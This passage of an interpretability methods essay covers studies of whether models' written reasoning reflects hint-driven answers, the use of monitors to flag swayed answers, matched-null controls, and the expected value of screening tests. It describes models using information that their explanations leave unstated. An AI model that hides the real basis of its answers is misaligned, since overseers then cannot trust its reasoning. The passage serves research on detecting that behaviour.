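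For example, a university might want to use the results of the authority-hint study to check whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims by authorities.

| Proposed use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Showing students the written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer | Not licensed | 73% of the reasoning texts mention the authority, but no test linked them to the model's computation |
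| Treating the answer as based on the written reasoning | Conditionally licensed | Nobody has tested whether editing the reasoning changes the answer |
| Using a monitor to flag answers that the hint changed, in similar cases | Licensed | The monitor was right in all 22 cases |

The last verdict depends heavily on the words "in similar cases", because a rule that used only the final answer did just as well in this test. A label such as "supported" doesn't show this, so readers still have to check the baseline.

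Li and colleagues also warn that confusing one property with another sends research effort to the wrong place. In a second study, they asked a jury of three language models to judge a 14-billion-parameter model's analyses of security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but gave the right label only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by labelling every analysis "correct". Two people agreed moderately well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.56, while the jury's agreement with either was only about 0.15, so the jury was the first thing to improve. Ablating a direction associated with one reasoning step also changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the model was using that step. A team that blamed the jury's low score on the written reasoning not reflecting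 what the model computed might have started a project to improve the reasoning instead.

A team could write a similar statement for a localization result. A patching test might support the link between a component and the behaviour, while the team only assumes what role the component plays. The purpose of a follow-up study would then be to test that assumption. If a test has already failed to support the component's link to the behaviour, there is no point in studying its role.

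### A control for each positive result

A team can meet the disclosure norm or write a licensing statement without running another experiment. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard that a claim can fail. Researchers must compare every positive result with a null that has gone through the same procedure but carries no information about the variable they are studying. Only the excess over the null counts as evidence:

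specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the null intervention

This study tested whether a model uses what actually caused its answer when it explains that answer afterwards. Each prompt said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models rarely mentioned the expert in their explanations, but they might still have used the information without saying so.

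Three common kinds of evidence seemed to support this at first. Each turned out to have a weakness that the right control exposed.

- A few components seemed to carry much of the effect. But the measurement did not separate them clearly enough from random components of the same kind in the same layers.
- Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the explanation by 0.194. Copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the copying itself.
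- A direction in the activations predicted which option the expert had named, with an R² of about 0.95 in the most promising model. Intervening on it had more effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels and fitted a new direction with the same procedure, that direction produced 61% to 76% of the effect.

The last result suggests caution in using random directions as a baseline. This claim would have passed that test, but comparison with a direction fitted to shuffled labels showed how much of the effect came from the fitting procedure.

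Eftekharizadeh set the pass criteria before examining the test data. The real effect had to differ clearly from zero, and the null had to account for less than half of it, even at the top of a 95% confidence interval. The null's effect also had to be small compared with the effect of changing the sentence itself. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer by how well the direction predicted the option, without looking at how well the intervention worked there. The researcher could revise a method on development data, but could not replace it after it had failed on the test set.

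Llama-3.2-1B, tested later, passed on one measure. The study reports two reasons to doubt this result. The real intervention and the null changed the activations by different amounts, and changing which option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. Passing is therefore necessary for the causal claim but does not prove it. Failing means only that the claim is "not established", because the model could use the information somewhere the researcher did not look.

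This is the most useful of the four proposals for a team choosing what to study next, since it can stop a project.

| Proposal | Main demand | Does it require a new experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey checklist | Say exactly what was localized and how | Only for claims about the best place to edit |
| Disclosure norm | List the assumptions and what would count against them | No |
| Licensing statement | Mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed | No, but an untested link makes the conclusion conditional |
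| Falsification standard | Beat a matched null by a margin fixed in advance | Yes |

The 50% limit is a matter of judgement, and a real mechanism could fail to meet it. A stricter test will exclude more artifacts but also more real mechanisms, and the right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The value of a screening test

An invented example shows how to weigh these costs. Suppose a follow-up study takes 20 weeks, and a successful one would be worth 60 weeks of effort to the team. It succeeds if the mechanism is real, which has a 25% chance, and is worth nothing otherwise. The expected return from starting at once is

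0.25 × 60 − 20 = −5 weeks

so the team should not start. Now suppose it can first run a two-week screening test, which passes 80% of real mechanisms and 10% of false ones. The chance of a real mechanism that passes is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the chance of a false one that passes is 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The team does the full study only after a pass, which happens 27.5% of the time. Its expected return is

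0.2 × 60 − 0.275 × 20 − 2 = +4.5 weeks

The test turns a poor project into a good one, mainly because the team avoids most of the studies that would have failed. After a pass, the chance that the mechanism is real is 0.2 / 0.275, or about 73%.

If the test shares a flaw with the original experiment, such as a flawed corruption method, half of the false mechanisms might pass instead of a tenth. The expected return would then be −1.5 weeks, and the team would do better to drop the idea untested. With the other numbers unchanged, the test is worth running only if fewer than 40% of false mechanisms pass.

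If the chance that the mechanism is real is below about 12% before screening, even the two-week screening test is not worth running. If it is above about 62%, the team should skip the test and start the study.

The example also assumes that a study of a real mechanism always succeeds. Nanda and colleagues' study of athletes failed even though the location was well supported. If only half of such studies succeed, the expected value of studying a real mechanism falls from 60 weeks to 30, and the return with screening falls to −1.5. Both figures fall by the same amount if a simpler method would provide half the benefit anyway, which is a good reason to try the simpler method first. Testing whether the mechanism is real does not help with either problem.

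### How the stakes change the decision

If V is the value of a successful study, the expected return is 0.25V − 20 from starting at once and 0.2V − 7.5 from screening first.

| Value if the mechanism is real | Start at once | Screen first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weeks | −12.5 | −1.5 | Do neither |
| 60 weeks | −5 | +4.5 | Screen first |
| 100 weeks | +5 | +12.5 | Screen first |
| 300 weeks | +55 | +52.5 | Start at once |

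Screening is the best choice when the value is between 37.5 and 250 weeks. Above 250 weeks, the loss from wrongly rejecting a fifth of the real mechanisms outweighs the time saved. In practice, a team with so much at stake would probably still run the test, but try a different one after a failure before giving up.

The case for curiosity is that a study occasionally leads to a much larger discovery. Suppose a study of a real mechanism is usually worth 60 weeks, but one in 50 also leads to a discovery worth another 10,000. That raises the average by 200 weeks to 260, which makes starting at once slightly better than screening. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on how often such discoveries happen and how much they are worth. Nobody can estimate either number, so a team could use the argument to justify nearly any study.

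High stakes can also make screening more important. The example so far assumes that studying a false mechanism wastes only the team's time, but the study might also produce a convincing wrong explanation that someone uses to build a faulty safety monitor. Suppose each study of a false mechanism does a further 40 weeks' worth of damage this way. With a potential value of 300 weeks, the return from starting at once falls from 55 weeks to 25, because 75% of the studies would be of false mechanisms. With screening, it falls only from 52.5 weeks to 49.5. A team that wants to understand a model for its own sake can therefore start with weaker evidence than a team whose explanation others will rely on for safety.
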